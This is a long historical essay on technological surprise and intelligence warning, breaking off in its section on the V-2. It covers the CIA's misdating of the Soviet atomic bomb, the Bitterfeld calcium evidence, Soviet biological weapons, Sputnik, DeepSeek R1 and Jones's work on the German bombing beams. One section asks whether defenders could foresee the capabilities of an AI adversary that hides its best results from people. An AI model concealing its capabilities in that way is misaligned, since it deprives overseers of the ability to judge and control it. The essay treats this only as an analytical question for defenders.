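# What the history of technological surprise says about anticipating a smarter adversary

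## What technological surprise is and how states try to warn of it

Technological surprise is harm or disadvantage from an adversary's technical capability that the defender did not expect to exist, to arrive so soon, or to be used that way. The adversary is the side that develops the capability, and the defender is the side that tries to foresee it.

A defender has to judge what a rival can build before seeing it used. A government that orders an air defence system today is choosing radars and missiles to counter aircraft that a rival may fly in 20 years. *Avoiding Technology Surprise for Tomorrow's Warfighter*, a 2009 National Academies report, describes a symposium of US military commands and intelligence staff. Participants put the buying cycle for major weapons at about 20 years, but those who produced technical intelligence said they spent most of their resources on questions about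 the next five. The people who choose the weapons therefore have little intelligence about the years beyond that.

### Four types of surprise

The US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's own intelligence service, has long had staff for this work. In 2005 it had a Technology Warning Division, whose task was to give "the earliest possible warning" of developments that could undermine US military superiority, according to the National Research Council's *Avoiding Surprise in an Era of Global Technology Advances* (2005). At the 2009 symposium it turned out that the participants had no standard definition of technological surprise. The DIA's Defense Warning Office, which sponsored the event, supplied one with four types:

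- A major breakthrough in science or engineering. The agency counts these as rare. Stealth aircraft, which the United States developed in secret to defeat Soviet radar, are an example.
- The discovery of a rival's secret progress. When the Cold War ended, the United States learned that the Soviet Union had gone on producing biological agents after pledging to stop.
- Progress faster than the defender expected. The agency's example was North Korea's nuclear programme; the Soviet atomic bomb of 1949 is an older one.
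- A new use of existing technology. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 used airliners as weapons, which took no new science at all.

The National Academies' *Preventing Technology Surprise* (2026), a study of the US Army's research programmes, uses the same four types and is the source of the stealth example. The boundaries between the types are loose. The study's committee classed Britain's breaking of the German Enigma cipher as secret progress, though it was as much a breakthrough in method. The types are still useful because each comes from a different mistake. A defender may be wrong about what is scientifically possible, which programmes exist, how fast they are moving, or what people will do with tools already on sale. More spies might uncover a hidden factory, but they would do little to help a defender whose own scientists think the technology is impossible.

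Knowing the science is not enough to protect a defender. In the Second World War the British used metallic chaff to fool German radar, and the Germans were unprepared for it, although they understood the mechanism and had tested a similar weapon. The 2026 National Academies committee, which takes the story from the strategy scholar Michael Handel, says the Germans had stopped their own programme for fear that the British would learn of it, but the British went ahead anyway. The committee defines surprise as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience, and expectations come from habit and planning as well as from knowledge.

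### From trace to action

Suppose a rival is building a sensor that can find submarines at great depth. The programme leaves traces that an outsider could observe: orders for unusual magnets, a new building at a naval laboratory, physicists who change jobs, or a run of published papers that suddenly stops. An analyst who understands the physics chooses indicators in advance, which are traces that are more likely if the rival is building the sensor than if it is not. When several indicators appear, analysts estimate what the device can do and when a navy could use it. The estimate becomes a warning when someone gives it to a person able to act, who might order quieter submarines or different patrol routes. *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) cites a CIA account of a similar sequence, a "fragile chain of warning" in which a breakdown at any step can cause failure.

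Warning can fail before an analyst has seen anything, because the adversary may leave few traces or the defender may be looking elsewhere. Participants in the 2009 symposium complained that companies, universities and government agencies outside intelligence generally did not pass on what they knew about threatening technology. However, participants in a follow-up symposium in 2010, described in the National Academies' *Considering Surprise*, argued that large and complex programmes take a long time and are difficult to keep secret, because the people who build them come out of a closely connected international university system. They acknowledged that a secret breakthrough would be highly disruptive.

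Choosing indicators is difficult. Proctor finds that writers on warning largely agree that an indicator should be timely, observable, valid, reliable, stable and unique. Much of the difficulty comes from uniqueness. For example, an order for powerful magnets is easy to observe, but hospitals also buy them for scanners. Analysts can express the strength of an indicator as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observation is if the programme exists than if it does not. They look above all for necessary steps, which are stages that every known route to the capability must pass through. All of this depends on someone knowing the routes, and the 2009 participants acknowledged that even people with deep technical expertise may be poorly equipped to turn it into discrete indicators for collectors to look for.

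The National Research Council committee of 2005 found another weakness at this step. Because the United States had traditionally assumed that it led the world in science, its analysts looked for signs that others were trying to catch up or were using known technology in new ways. Analysts who looked only for these signs would not notice a rival that was already ahead.

The DIA borrowed the terms for its estimates from weather forecasting. At the level called Futures, analysts see that a threat is possible and work out what they might observe if it became real. At Watch, they monitor publications and communications for breakthroughs. Warning, used here in a narrower sense than elsewhere, means that observations point to a working prototype, and Alert means that a known adversary has an operational capability. The 2005 committee liked the scale because it does not require analysts to give dates,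 and the committee thought that predictions with dates were almost always inaccurate. However, weapons buyers need dates, and the scale does not provide them.

A sound estimate still has to reach the right person in time, and that person has to believe it. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) separates failures of analysis, of communication inside an organisation, and of political reception, and treats success in each as a matter of degree. The last messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of 7 December 1941, when it may have been too late to act effectively. In early 2022, the problem was political reception. US intelligence warned in great detail that Russia could invade Ukraine. The Biden administration accepted the warning, but the French and German governments remained unconvinced, in part because they remembered how wrong American intelligence had been about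 Iraq.

Henry Kissinger, as US national security adviser, reputedly told intelligence officers, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me." Incentives help explain such reactions. According to The Cipher Brief's *Why Correct Intelligence Often Fails*, leaders who act on a warning that proves wrong face visible consequences, whereas the consequences of ignoring a correct one are spread across colleagues, predecessors and the institution. This gives leaders a reason to wait for better evidence. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, argues that the idea of an unambiguous warning gives policymakers a false sense of security. The reason is that the time left to prevent a threat shrinks as the threat becomes clearer, as in a Pentagon model that Proctor describes.

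### Capability, intention and the question of who is surprised

Writers on warning usually define a threat as capability plus intention. Much early American work was about intention. Patton's *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, a once-secret CIA article, describes an effort to tell in advance whether the Soviet Union or another communist state meant to start hostilities. Warning of technology is mostly about capability. Davis's *Strategic Warning*, a CIA paper, distinguishes tactical warning of a specific attack from strategic warning, which describes dangers in broad terms so that officials can prepare. Most warning of technology would count as strategic under this definition.

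There is a good argument for giving capabilities priority over intentions. A US task force on warning observed in 1992 that foreign leaders in a developing crisis often have not yet made the decisions that analysts are trying to predict. Spies cannot discover a decision before it is made, but a weapons programme takes years and produces evidence along the way. Handel concluded that it is always safer to plan for an enemy's capabilities than for his intentions. But defenders misjudge capabilities too, sometimes with excellent information. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, Israeli intelligence reportedly had a copy of the invasion plan and saw training that matched it. According to an essay in Military Strategy Magazine, officials did not dispute these reports but judged that Hamas could breach the border barrier in no more than a few places. Hamas breached it in about 30. It used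 mostly ordinary technology (bulldozers, motorcycles, powered paragliders, drones), and officials misjudged what people could do with it against an army that was not on alert.

Surprise also depends on whom one asks. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise*, a May 2026 Hoover Institution paper by Langan Riekhof and Lin, defines strategic technological surprises as developments that "significantly and unexpectedly invalidate core planning assumptions", alter a strategic domain and so require a major response. The definition requires the surprised party to be a decision-maker responsible for the policy in question. Langan Riekhof and Lin admit that, under this definition, whether a development counts as strategic depends partly on how policymakers choose to react to it.

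Their main example is R1, a model that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released in 2025. It shocked US policymakers, who had assumed that China could not produce globally competitive AI at scale. Most AI researchers were not shocked, because papers, patents and commercial activity had shown the progress as it happened. Regular conversation between officials and researchers might have made a large difference, whereas more intelligence collection would have done little. That remedy is not available when the experts are also surprised, because officials have nobody better informed to consult. Assessing a claim that a technology "came as a surprise" therefore requires identifying who had failed to expect it.

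### False alarms, mirror-imaging and deception

A false alarm is a warning of a capability that does not exist or does not arrive. Defenders can reduce false alarms by demanding more evidence, but they will then miss more real threats or recognise them later. Reginald Jones, the British pioneer of technical intelligence in the Second World War, said that intelligence must "bark at the right time". Writers whom Proctor reviews disagree about which error is worse. Some hold that leaders forgive a false alarm much more readily than a missed attack, while others reply that repeated false alarms dull everyone's reactions. The errors are also difficult to count, because a warning that leads a government to deter or prevent the danger can look just like a false alarm afterwards, as Ikani notes.

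Mirror-imaging means assuming that an adversary will follow the same path, move at the same pace or make the same choices as one's own side would. Participants in the 2009 and 2010 symposia mostly described it in cultural terms, as a habit of judging foreign intentions by American values. It also affects technical judgement. When US export controls cut Chinese engineers off from the most advanced chips, outside observers, who were used to solving problems with better hardware, treated the lack of those chips as a firm limit. The engineers wrote software that got more out of the hardware they had. Langan Riekhof and Lin call this a failure of imagination. The observers had asked whether China could make progress the way they would.

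Denial means hiding true traces, and deception means planting false ones. In the months before its attack, Hamas discussed the plan only through couriers and secure landlines. Meanwhile, its members spoke openly of a decision not to renew hostilities, using systems they knew Israel had compromised. Some Israeli analysts already believed that Hamas now preferred better economic relations to fighting. The false traces reinforced that belief, which is easier than changing it.

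### Why the question is now asked of AI

By late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had left open for decades and had found new results in cryptography, the science of codes on which computer security depends. This gives people a practical reason to ask whether they could foresee a dangerous capability in an AI system that was a superior adversary, meaning one that knows science or methods the defender does not. Proving a theorem is evidence of capability and not of intention, but the defender's difficulty is with capability anyway. Analysts choose indicators by working through the routes to a weapon that they know about, and a superior adversary may have found another. Participants in the 2010 symposium were confident that large programmes are hard to keep secret because the human scientists who work on them talk to one another. That reasoning would apply poorly to research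 that an AI system did largely by itself.

Four kinds of evidence bear on whether defenders could cope. Case histories give the most detail about how warning works, but historians know far more about failures than about successes, which are less visible and often stay classified. Readers also tend to judge a warning by how events turned out, although the outcome is an unreliable guide to how well the analyst reasoned. Scored records, in which researchers compare many forecasts with what happened, partly correct for these problems, but they cover only questions that somebody thought to ask, which may exclude the worst surprises. Theorists can work out what makes an indicator informative and how a cleverer adversary might defeat it, but they rely on assumptions about that adversary that nobody has been able to check. The observed progress of AI is the most direct evidence but also the most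 recent. It consists largely of results that developers chose to announce, on problems that people had set, whereas a hostile system would have reasons to hide its best results.

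## Surprises that came although evidence was at hand

The Soviet Union exploded its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. Five days earlier, the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had circulated a report that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. American and British intelligence had been collecting evidence on the Soviet programme since the end of the war, and some of it was excellent. The case shows in unusual detail how a defender can have strong evidence of a weapon and still be surprised by it.

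### How the CIA dated the Soviet bomb

The CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates, which combined intelligence from across the government, was responsible for tracking Soviet work on the atomic bomb. Its nuclear analysts were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the American bomb. According to *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), they hoped at first to follow Soviet progress through published papers. But Soviet physicists had stopped discussing atomic energy openly when the Second World War began, and the interior ministry ran the new weapons sites. These sites were in dense forest deep inside the country and did not appear on maps, according to *Cold War Atomic Intel*, an article in the CIA's journal. By March 1948 the CIA's field officers were reporting that no useful scientific information was leaving the Soviet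 Union.

The analysts therefore worked from what they could estimate from outside, mainly industrial capacity and uranium ore supplies, and filled the gaps with American experience. In their first estimate, they called any ten-year projection of Soviet output "at best educated guesswork". Steury traces how their dates changed, and Burr (2009), in a collection of declassified documents for the National Security Archive, adds the July 1949 estimate.

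| Date of estimate | Earliest date for a Soviet bomb | Most probable date |
|---|---|---|
| October 1946 | 1950 | Some time between 1950 and 1953 |
| June 1947 | January 1950 | None given |
| December 1947 | Almost certainly not before 1951 | None given, but doubtful before 1953 |
| July 1948 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Mid-1950, or mid-1951 if the Soviets used only one method to make bomb fuel | Mid-1953 |
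| 24 August 1949 | Mid-1950 | Mid-1953 |

The analysts started with a range that began only months after the real date, then put more and more weight on its later end. Langan Riekhof and Lin put the error at five years or more, but the 1948 memorandum they cite gives mid-1953, an error of just under four years.

### Calcium from Bitterfeld

In December 1946 a chemical engineer from Bitterfeld, a huge chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany, came forward in Berlin. He reported that the plant had begun to make 500 kilograms of metallic calcium a day, and that trucks took it away every afternoon in boxes addressed to a town in Ukraine. Lowenhaupt, one of the American analysts, recalls the investigation that followed in *Chasing Bitterfeld Calcium*. His section had been waiting for a lead like this. During the war a German firm had used calcium to turn uranium oxide into uranium metal. The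 analysts already knew that Nikolaus Riehl of that firm was now working for the Soviets with his whole research team.

By mid-January 1947 they had learned from further reports that the Soviets required 30 tons of calcium metal a month, and that the plant had to distil it to make it pure enough. (Steury treats the 30 tons as actual shipments, but Lowenhaupt calls it the requirement.) American firms made three to five tons a year for non-nuclear uses, so the Soviet requirement was about 70 to 120 times as large.

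The calcium's purity mattered even more than its quantity. A reactor works because neutrons from one splitting uranium atom split others. Boron and some other elements absorb neutrons, and tiny amounts in the uranium can stop the reaction. Impurities in the calcium end up in the uranium, so a reactor builder needs very pure calcium, and hardly anyone else does.

The analysts looked hard for an innocent explanation. They interviewed engineers who had left Bitterfeld and asked American firms what calcium was for, while the British surveyed its uses at home and on the continent. During the war Bitterfeld had made about five tons a month of 95 per cent pure calcium, which manufacturers used to remove the last traces of gas from radio valves. It had also made some 20 tons a month of calcium alloys for railway bearings. No German industry had needed 30 tons a month of distilled calcium. Such an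 order would hardly have occurred without a programme to make reactor fuel, so the likelihood ratio was very high.

Other evidence supported this. A source with access to the firm's records brought out papers showing that three rail cars of calcium had left on 26 July 1947 for Elektrostal, a town east of Moscow. An older report in the files recorded three carloads of uranium ore going there. Adolf Krebs, a German physicist who fled to the West after returning from a job interview in Elektrostal, described Riehl's team processing uranium on a production scale. By late 1947 an American laboratory had analysed samples of the distilled calcium and found it pure enough for reactors. A British agent then supplied monthly shipping figures, box by box. Lowenhaupt thought that by 1948 the two allies knew as much about the technical side of the calcium operation as the Russians did.

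The analysts could also use the calcium to estimate the programme's size. Two calcium atoms take the fluorine from one molecule of uranium fluoride, leaving uranium metal. Two calcium atoms weigh about 80 units and a uranium atom weighs 238, so a ton of calcium can free at most about three tons of uranium. Real plants produce less. In 1949 the analysts estimated that a stock of 680 tons of calcium could have made 1,500 tons of uranium, or about 2.2 tons per ton of calcium. A plant that made 30 tons of raw calcium a month could supply about 25 tons of distilled calcium, enough to make 50 to 60 tons of uranium a month, or about 660 tons a year. Two reactors like those at Hanford, the American plutonium works, would have needed roughly 700 tons for their first loading and a year of running.

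### Prewar geology and the American timetable

On 1 June 1947 the analysts wrote that the calcium pointed to two plutonium reactors with a combined power of 500 megawatts. But they estimated that the Soviet Union had only 514 tons of uranium oxide in hand and 2,200 tons of uranium in reserves, which they judged too little for such a project. They concluded that the programme was going badly and that the Soviets had made at most enough metal for a very small pilot reactor.

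The lack of known Soviet ore was weak evidence, because the country had only just begun to search for uranium. The ore figures looked like hard data, but they came from geological surveys made before the war, when nobody had much reason to look for it. The United States had access to ore that was at least half uranium, whereas Soviet ore often contained 1 or 2 per cent. Britain and America had brought the main sources elsewhere under their control, and from April 1946 they also restricted exports of equipment. Yet by 1946 Soviet miners were working poor but usable deposits in the Urals. The analysts had no direct evidence of these mines, but they knew that a former director of the Czech uranium mines was prospecting for the Soviets near Tashkent.

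Ore supply was also a poor basis for predicting when the Soviets would have their first bomb, although a shortage could limit the size of their arsenal. By the analysts' later figures, one Hanford-type reactor needed about 100 tons of uranium to start and 250 tons a year to run. The oxide they believed the Soviets already had would have supplied such a reactor for more than a year, and a year's running would have produced enough plutonium for several bombs. In the summer of 1948 the CIA concluded that Soviet reserves were larger than it had thought. Its memorandum to President Truman, *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948), raised the number of bombs expected by 1955 but did not change the expected date of the first.

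The analysts used the American timetable to estimate the earliest date for a Soviet bomb. The first American reactor started in December 1942, and the first bomb test followed about 31 months later, in July 1945. If the Soviets had reached the pilot reactor stage in June 1947 and then kept the American pace, they would have had a bomb in January 1950, the date that the June 1947 report gives as the "absolute lower limit". In fact, the first Soviet reactor had started on Christmas Day 1946. Adding 31 months to that date gives the end of July 1949, a month before the actual test.

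Steury argues that American experience did not offer a valid timeline for the Soviet programme, but the arithmetic supports a narrower criticism. American experience gave nearly the right interval between reactor and bomb, although with a single case this may be luck. The analysts' mistakes were to start that interval about six months late, treat the American pace as the worst case, and add three years for Soviet difficulties. They had some evidence of difficulties, since the 1948 memorandum mentions a report that "the highest Soviet authority" had been seriously disturbed by the lack of progress in the summer of 1947. But the Soviets also had help that the Americans had lacked. They knew that a bomb would work, they could read the official American account of how it was made, and they had spies inside the Manhattan Project. Burr estimates that espionage saved them a year or two, but the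 CIA's analysts believed until at least 1950 that it had saved them no time.

The Bitterfeld plant had even provided evidence of the first Soviet reactor. In November 1946 the Soviets sent the plant purity limits that they had worked out from theory. In February 1947 they replaced these with realistic ones, because by then they had a working reactor. The Americans noticed the change but attributed it to tests on a small mock-up. The limits also suggested that the Soviets were using graphite to slow the reactor's neutrons, because they were strict enough for graphite, while a reactor that uses heavy water tolerates many more impurities. The analysts missed this through mirror-imaging. American engineers used the same pure uranium in both types of reactor, so the analysts assumed that the Soviets might do likewise, and as late as 1949 they still listed heavy water as an alternative.

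Confidence in Soviet backwardness went well beyond the CIA. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, expected the Soviets to need 20 years to build an atomic bomb. He had consulted American industrialists in May and June 1945 (Houghton 2014, *(W)Archives*). A manager at DuPont, the chemical company that built the Hanford plutonium plant, remembered a Moscow ammonia plant where Soviet workers let machinery "pound itself to death". Union Carbide's vice-president thought the Soviets would need at least ten years to build a plant like the one in which his company enriched uranium. However, DuPont's president thought a plant like Hanford would take them "at least four or five years" if they had the basic plans, and the president of Westinghouse thought a different type of enrichment plant might take about three with German help. The shorter estimates implied Soviet plants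 between 1948 and 1950. According to Houghton, Groves nonetheless became more confident of his own figure with each industrialist he consulted.

Lowenhaupt blames hubris for the ore estimate prevailing over the calcium evidence. Steury adds that analysts with scientific backgrounds may have been unused to information from covert sources, and that the office was busy with other matters, such as the Berlin blockade. The office wrote roughly 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. A month after the test, Willard Machle, the CIA's head of scientific intelligence, complained that the agency had relied on geological reasoning to estimate Soviet uranium.

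Burr goes further and writes that the office failed to consider the calcium reports. Lowenhaupt's memoir, the source of most of what historians know about Bitterfeld, suggests that the analysts considered the reports but discounted them. In mid-1949 the calcium implied up to 1,500 tons of uranium, while the ore estimate gave 850 tons as probable and 1,320 as possible. The analysts judged that the Soviets would likely choose one 250-megawatt reactor instead of two. The first Soviet production reactor had a power of 100 megawatts, so the analysts had not underestimated its size. The calcium was better evidence of the programme's scale than of its timing, and even an analyst who trusted it fully would have needed other evidence to predict a test in August 1949.

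### How air sampling revealed the test

The CIA did not foresee the test, but American officials had prepared to detect one. In April 1947 Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, argued that constant monitoring of radioactivity in the upper air might be the only way to discover another country's test. According to Invention & Technology's *How To Detect An Atomic Bomb*, this was difficult because the instruments that had picked up American fallout thousands of miles away were operated by people who knew when to look. In September 1947 Dwight Eisenhower, then Army chief of staff, assigned the air force to build a detection system. By the spring of 1949 an interim network was running routinely.

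An atomic explosion in the air scatters radioactive fragments of split atoms, which winds carry for thousands of miles. On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska carried filters to catch such debris, and technicians found radioactivity on them. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused all 111 of the detection system's earlier alerts, so the air force sent up more flights. A private laboratory and the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos analysed the samples separately. The navy also found debris in rainwater, and the British collected it north of Scotland. Because the fragments decay at known rates, chemists could work out their age. Burr's documents show that the chemists identified a plutonium bomb and dated the explosion to between 27 and 30 August.

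On 20 September a group of senior scientists led by Vannevar Bush, who had overseen American wartime research, told the air force that they supported this finding. The same day, the CIA's Office of Reports and Estimates issued a paper that again gave mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman announced the Soviet test three days later.

In October the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, told a congressional committee, "I don't think we were taken by surprise." He argued that the agency had been off by only a few months, counting from mid-1950, its earliest possible date. The committee's chairman then read out the agency's most probable date, which was three years later. Because the estimate included both dates, Hillenkoetter could defend it by citing the one that was closer.

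The detection worked because testing a bomb in the open air inevitably releases debris. It also required luck. The next routine British flight was not due until 14 September and might have missed important evidence, and analysts found useful signals in sound recordings of the blast only when they re-examined them later.

### Did divided organisation cause the failure?

In a later book, *The Nuclear Spies* (2019), Houghton, whose article describes Groves and the industrialists, blames the way the government organised its intelligence. During the war Groves controlled all American intelligence on the German atomic programme, and Houghton counts that effort as a success. After the war the government broke up this system, the new CIA had little power over the military services, and no single authority could bring the evidence together. Houghton concludes that scientific intelligence needs central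 control.

Some contemporary evidence supports Houghton. Steury notes that, months before the test, a committee investigating the office criticised it for a "lack of coordination" in scientific intelligence. But the reviewers in *Book Review Roundtable* (Jackson, Gallagher and colleagues) are unconvinced. Timothy McDonnell offers access as a simpler explanation. American teams learned the truth about Germany by following an invading army and capturing German scientists, which nobody could do in the Soviet Union. Joshua Rovner argues that central control would have helped only if better estimates had existed in scattered offices. But Houghton's own evidence shows that officials broadly shared the same wrong belief, and a powerful chief might have made it harder to change.

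The June 1947 report supports Rovner. It contains the calcium and ore figures side by side, because the same small group of analysts had both. No office was withholding the calcium evidence from another, but the analysts trusted the wrong figure.

Better forecasts existed outside the intelligence services. Nancy Gallagher points out that several scientists and diplomats had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets could test a bomb by 1949. Officials mostly ignored them. Houghton thinks the scientists had lost influence by campaigning for international control of atomic energy, whereas Gallagher thinks Groves and his allies deliberately excluded them. In either case, people who understood the physics had little influence on the estimate. It is less clear that officials could have known whom to believe, because forecasts ranged from four years to never and at least one was likely to be close anyway.

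### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The equipment for biological weapons has many innocent uses, unlike Bitterfeld's distilled calcium, which had almost none. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons, and then secretly enlarged its own programme. It hid much of the work in Biopreparat, an organisation that outwardly developed medicines and vaccines.

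Western intelligence could see some of the buildings and follow some of the scientists. But a vaccine plant also needs large fermenters and laboratories that keep dangerous microbes in, and a satellite photograph cannot show what is growing in a tank. The most striking evidence came in 1979, when an outbreak of anthrax killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk, a city with a military biological laboratory. American officials suspected an accident at the laboratory. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which some Western scientists found plausible because anthrax infects livestock.

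Western analysts suspected for years that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but most of the traces they found were nearly as likely to come from a civilian industry as from a weapons programme. More photographs would have added little. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described what the organisation was for. The programme was far larger than Western governments had supposed. They needed an insider's account because vaccine work and weapons work differed largely in their purpose.

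### Germany and the radar foil

Germany had the knowledge in its own laboratories to anticipate Window, the British codename for radar-jamming foil, or chaff. Aircraft drop thousands of metallic strips, each of which reflects the radar beam, so the operator on the ground can no longer pick out the bombers among the echoes.

German radar specialists and their superiors had seen the evidence in Germany's own test results, but the authorities' fear that the British would hear of the work kept them from developing a defence. Handel, whom the 2026 National Academies committee quotes, calls this an "ostrich-like irrational policy". That is a little harsh, because the British had the same fear and held Window back for more than a year before first using it, over Hamburg in July 1943. Keeping a weapon secret so that an enemy will not copy it can be sensible, but the Germans were wrong to let secrecy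 stop the search for a countermeasure, which they would need if the British thought of the idea independently.

Handel concludes that a state should assume its enemy knows as much as it does. This rule would have helped Germany in this case, because Germany needed only to take its own discovery seriously, but it does not help against an enemy that knows more.

### Sputnik and DeepSeek R1

*Sputnik and US Intelligence* (Ryan and Keeley, 2017), an article from the CIA's journal, shows that President Eisenhower had received warnings for years before Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, went into orbit on 4 October 1957. The declassified record contradicts the many accounts that describe the launch as a shock to the American government.

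The Soviets did little to hide their plans. In 1955 they announced that they would launch a satellite during the International Geophysical Year, a scientific research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. That December, American intelligence estimated that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and in March 1957 it moved the date up to 1957. That spring, spy planes photographed activity at a second Soviet missile site. A July report quoted a Soviet scientist who expected a launch in September or October.

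Some of these traces were ambiguous. The same rocket could launch a satellite or test an intercontinental missile, and in April the analysts could not tell which the Soviets were preparing. At least one warning was also held up inside the CIA. Eloise Page, who worked on the collection of scientific intelligence, recalled years later that by May 1957 her unit knew the launch would fall between 20 September and 4 October. Colonel Jack White, who headed the relevant committee, refused to circulate this because it came from Soviet public statements, which he did not believe. Page bet him a case of champagne and won. The earliest report Ryan and Keeley could find was the one from July, so Page may have remembered the date as earlier than it was.

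Eisenhower knew from intelligence that the Soviet Union might launch a satellite first. He had still chosen a slower civilian satellite project over an army proposal to launch about a year sooner. He wanted to keep satellite research from interfering with the missile programme, and he hoped that a peaceful satellite would establish the right to fly over other countries in space. Advisers had warned him that coming second would hurt the United States. In May 1955 his assistant Nelson Rockefeller called it "a race that we cannot afford to lose", but Eisenhower disagreed. Sputnik surprised the public, the press and most of Congress, who had not seen the intelligence, and they reacted more strongly than Eisenhower had expected.

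The CIA has an interest in this version of events. Houghton said in Code and Dagger's *CIA to Release New Sputnik Documents* (2017) that agencies sometimes write such documents to cover themselves, although he also thought Eisenhower had understood the situation. CIA reviewers admitted in 1958 that the agency had estimated when the Soviets could launch a satellite but had not predicted that they would launch one.

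The signs that DeepSeek's R1 was coming were public, but US officials had too little contact with the AI researchers who had followed them. Langan Riekhof and Lin point out that even the method that helped DeepSeek make up for its lack of the best chips was not new. Programmers had known for decades how to fit software closely to particular hardware, but they had largely stopped doing it because each new generation of chips was so much cheaper and faster. Outside observers therefore overlooked an approach that their own engineers had once used.

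Langan Riekhof and Lin do not measure what researchers and officials expected before the release, so some of the contrast may come from experts' hindsight. The closer contact with experts that they recommend would also have helped little with Sputnik, because Eisenhower already had good briefings and more of them would probably not have changed his policy.

### The limits of studying failures

Historians chose most of these cases because warning failed, and Rovner notes that choosing cases this way makes it hard to test explanations of why some efforts succeed and others do not. For example, finding that analysts relied on their own country's experience in every failure would prove little if analysts who gave correct warnings relied on it just as much.

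Case histories also make the decisive clue look easier to spot than it was, because a historian who knows about the bomb can leave out false leads that an analyst in 1947 had to consider. The Bitterfeld reports gave Lowenhaupt's section half a dozen supposed destinations for the calcium, including Leningrad, Kiev and Magnitogorsk, and he wrote that they were "lucky — or wise" to settle on Elektrostal. The section also spent a great deal of effort on the theory that the Soviets would switch from calcium to magnesium, which led nowhere.

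To judge how far to trust a clue like the calcium, analysts would need to know how often equally striking clues have pointed to nothing. They can't learn this from a collection of surprises, because nobody remembers the false clues that analysts correctly set aside. An analyst who always trusted alarming shipments over reassuring surveys would have done better on the Soviet bomb, but would also have warned of some weapons that nobody was building, and a collection of surprises doesn't show how many.

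## Weapons detected or countered in time

Successful warnings provide a comparison that is missing from a collection of surprises. The best-documented ones come from Britain in the Second World War, and the main witness is Reginald Jones, a physicist who made many of the deductions behind them. He wrote and lectured about them for half a century, so the accounts are unusually detailed but tend to favour the arguments he won.

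### How Jones found the German bombing beams

Jones joined the intelligence branch of the British Air Staff in September 1939 as its only scientist. In February 1940 the Admiralty vetoed an assistant for him because there was "not enough work to justify the employment of two people", as he recalled in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Air Intelligence* (1997).

Early in 1940 the British obtained a German document that mentioned a radio system for blind bombing (bombing without sight of the target). In March prisoners began to talk about something called Knickebein ("bent leg"). These details come from the notes to the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence*, a reprint of a lecture that Jones gave in 1947. A captured note also gave Knickebein a bearing of 315 degrees. According to HistoryNet, this suggested a beam, because an ordinary radio beacon transmits in every direction and has no bearing.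 If a second beam crossed the first over a target, a crew could fly along one and drop its bombs on reaching the other.

On 5 June the Royal Air Force (RAF) intercepted a message from the chief signals officer of a German bomber formation, Fliegerkorps IV, reporting that the Cleves Knickebein was confirmed at a position over England. According to *Beams from Germany*, a short history by the US National Security Agency, the officers who received the message could not understand it. Jones concluded that the Germans had a transmitter at Cleves, a town near the Dutch border. The formation flew only Heinkel 111 bombers, and the British already knew which radios these carried, so the beam's frequency had to be between 28 and 35 megacycles per second.

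Nobody had found a receiver for such a beam in a crashed bomber. Jones asked the people who had searched the wrecks whether anything was odd about the equipment for landing in poor visibility. They replied that the only odd thing was its high sensitivity, which they could not explain. (*German Bombers Misled by British Homing Device*, a 1971 newspaper article, tells this part of the story.) A landing aid has to work only near an airfield, but a bomber following a beam from Germany would need to pick up a much fainter signal.

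An authority on radio waves told the government that Jones must be wrong, because such short waves could not bend far enough round the earth to reach a bomber over England. The objection was reasonable, since the horizon from an aircraft at 5,000 feet is about 140 kilometres away and Cleves is more than 400 kilometres from the English Midlands. Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, was also sceptical at first. Others relied on mirror-imaging, the assumption that an adversary will act as one's own side does. At a cabinet meeting on 21 June someone asked why the Germans would want a beam when British pilots managed without one.

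An aircraft with a suitable receiver could test the idea by flying through the place where the beam should be. The first flights found nothing, and photographs of Cleves showed no likely aerial. At the cabinet meeting, Jones explained his evidence for 20 minutes, and Churchill approved further investigation. That afternoon, officials were inclined to cancel the flights, but Jones said he would make sure the prime minister knew who had countermanded his orders. An Anson aircraft then picked up a narrow beam at 31.5 megacycles, inside the predicted band. Jones dates the discovery to that night, while the NSA dates it to the next day.

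The British had about two months to build jammers before the Germans began their main night bombing campaign. Many bombs meant for London fell in open country. The Germans then turned to a more accurate system, the X-Gerät. Jones's section worked out its principle and radio frequencies, but the British had measured one property of the signal wrongly, so their jamming did little until almost the end of the year. Because of that error, they failed to stop a specialist German unit from using the system to mark Coventry with incendiaries for the bombers behind it.

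They did better against a third system, the Y-Gerät, because they had an early description of part of it. Soon after the war began, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous offer of information about German weapons. The BBC signalled British interest by changing the opening words of a German news broadcast, as the writer had asked, and in November 1939 the Oslo Report arrived. It described two kinds of radar, glider bombs, large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. Many officials thought it was a German hoax because no one person could know so much. (The writer was Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at Siemens.) Jones trusted the report and guessed that the Y-Gerät would use a method it mentioned for measuring an aircraft's distance by radio. The British jammed the system the first time the Germans relied on it to mark targets.

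### The V-2 and the wrong fuel

The Oslo Report was much less help with the rockets. According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, London heard practically nothing more about them for three years, while intelligence officers dealt with more urgent problems. On 3 October 1942 the German army's long-range rocket, later known as the V-2, flew perfectly from Peenemünde and reached a height of more than 50 miles. Reports of rocket trials on the Baltic began to reach London within about three months. A captured senior officer also revealed more than he intended.

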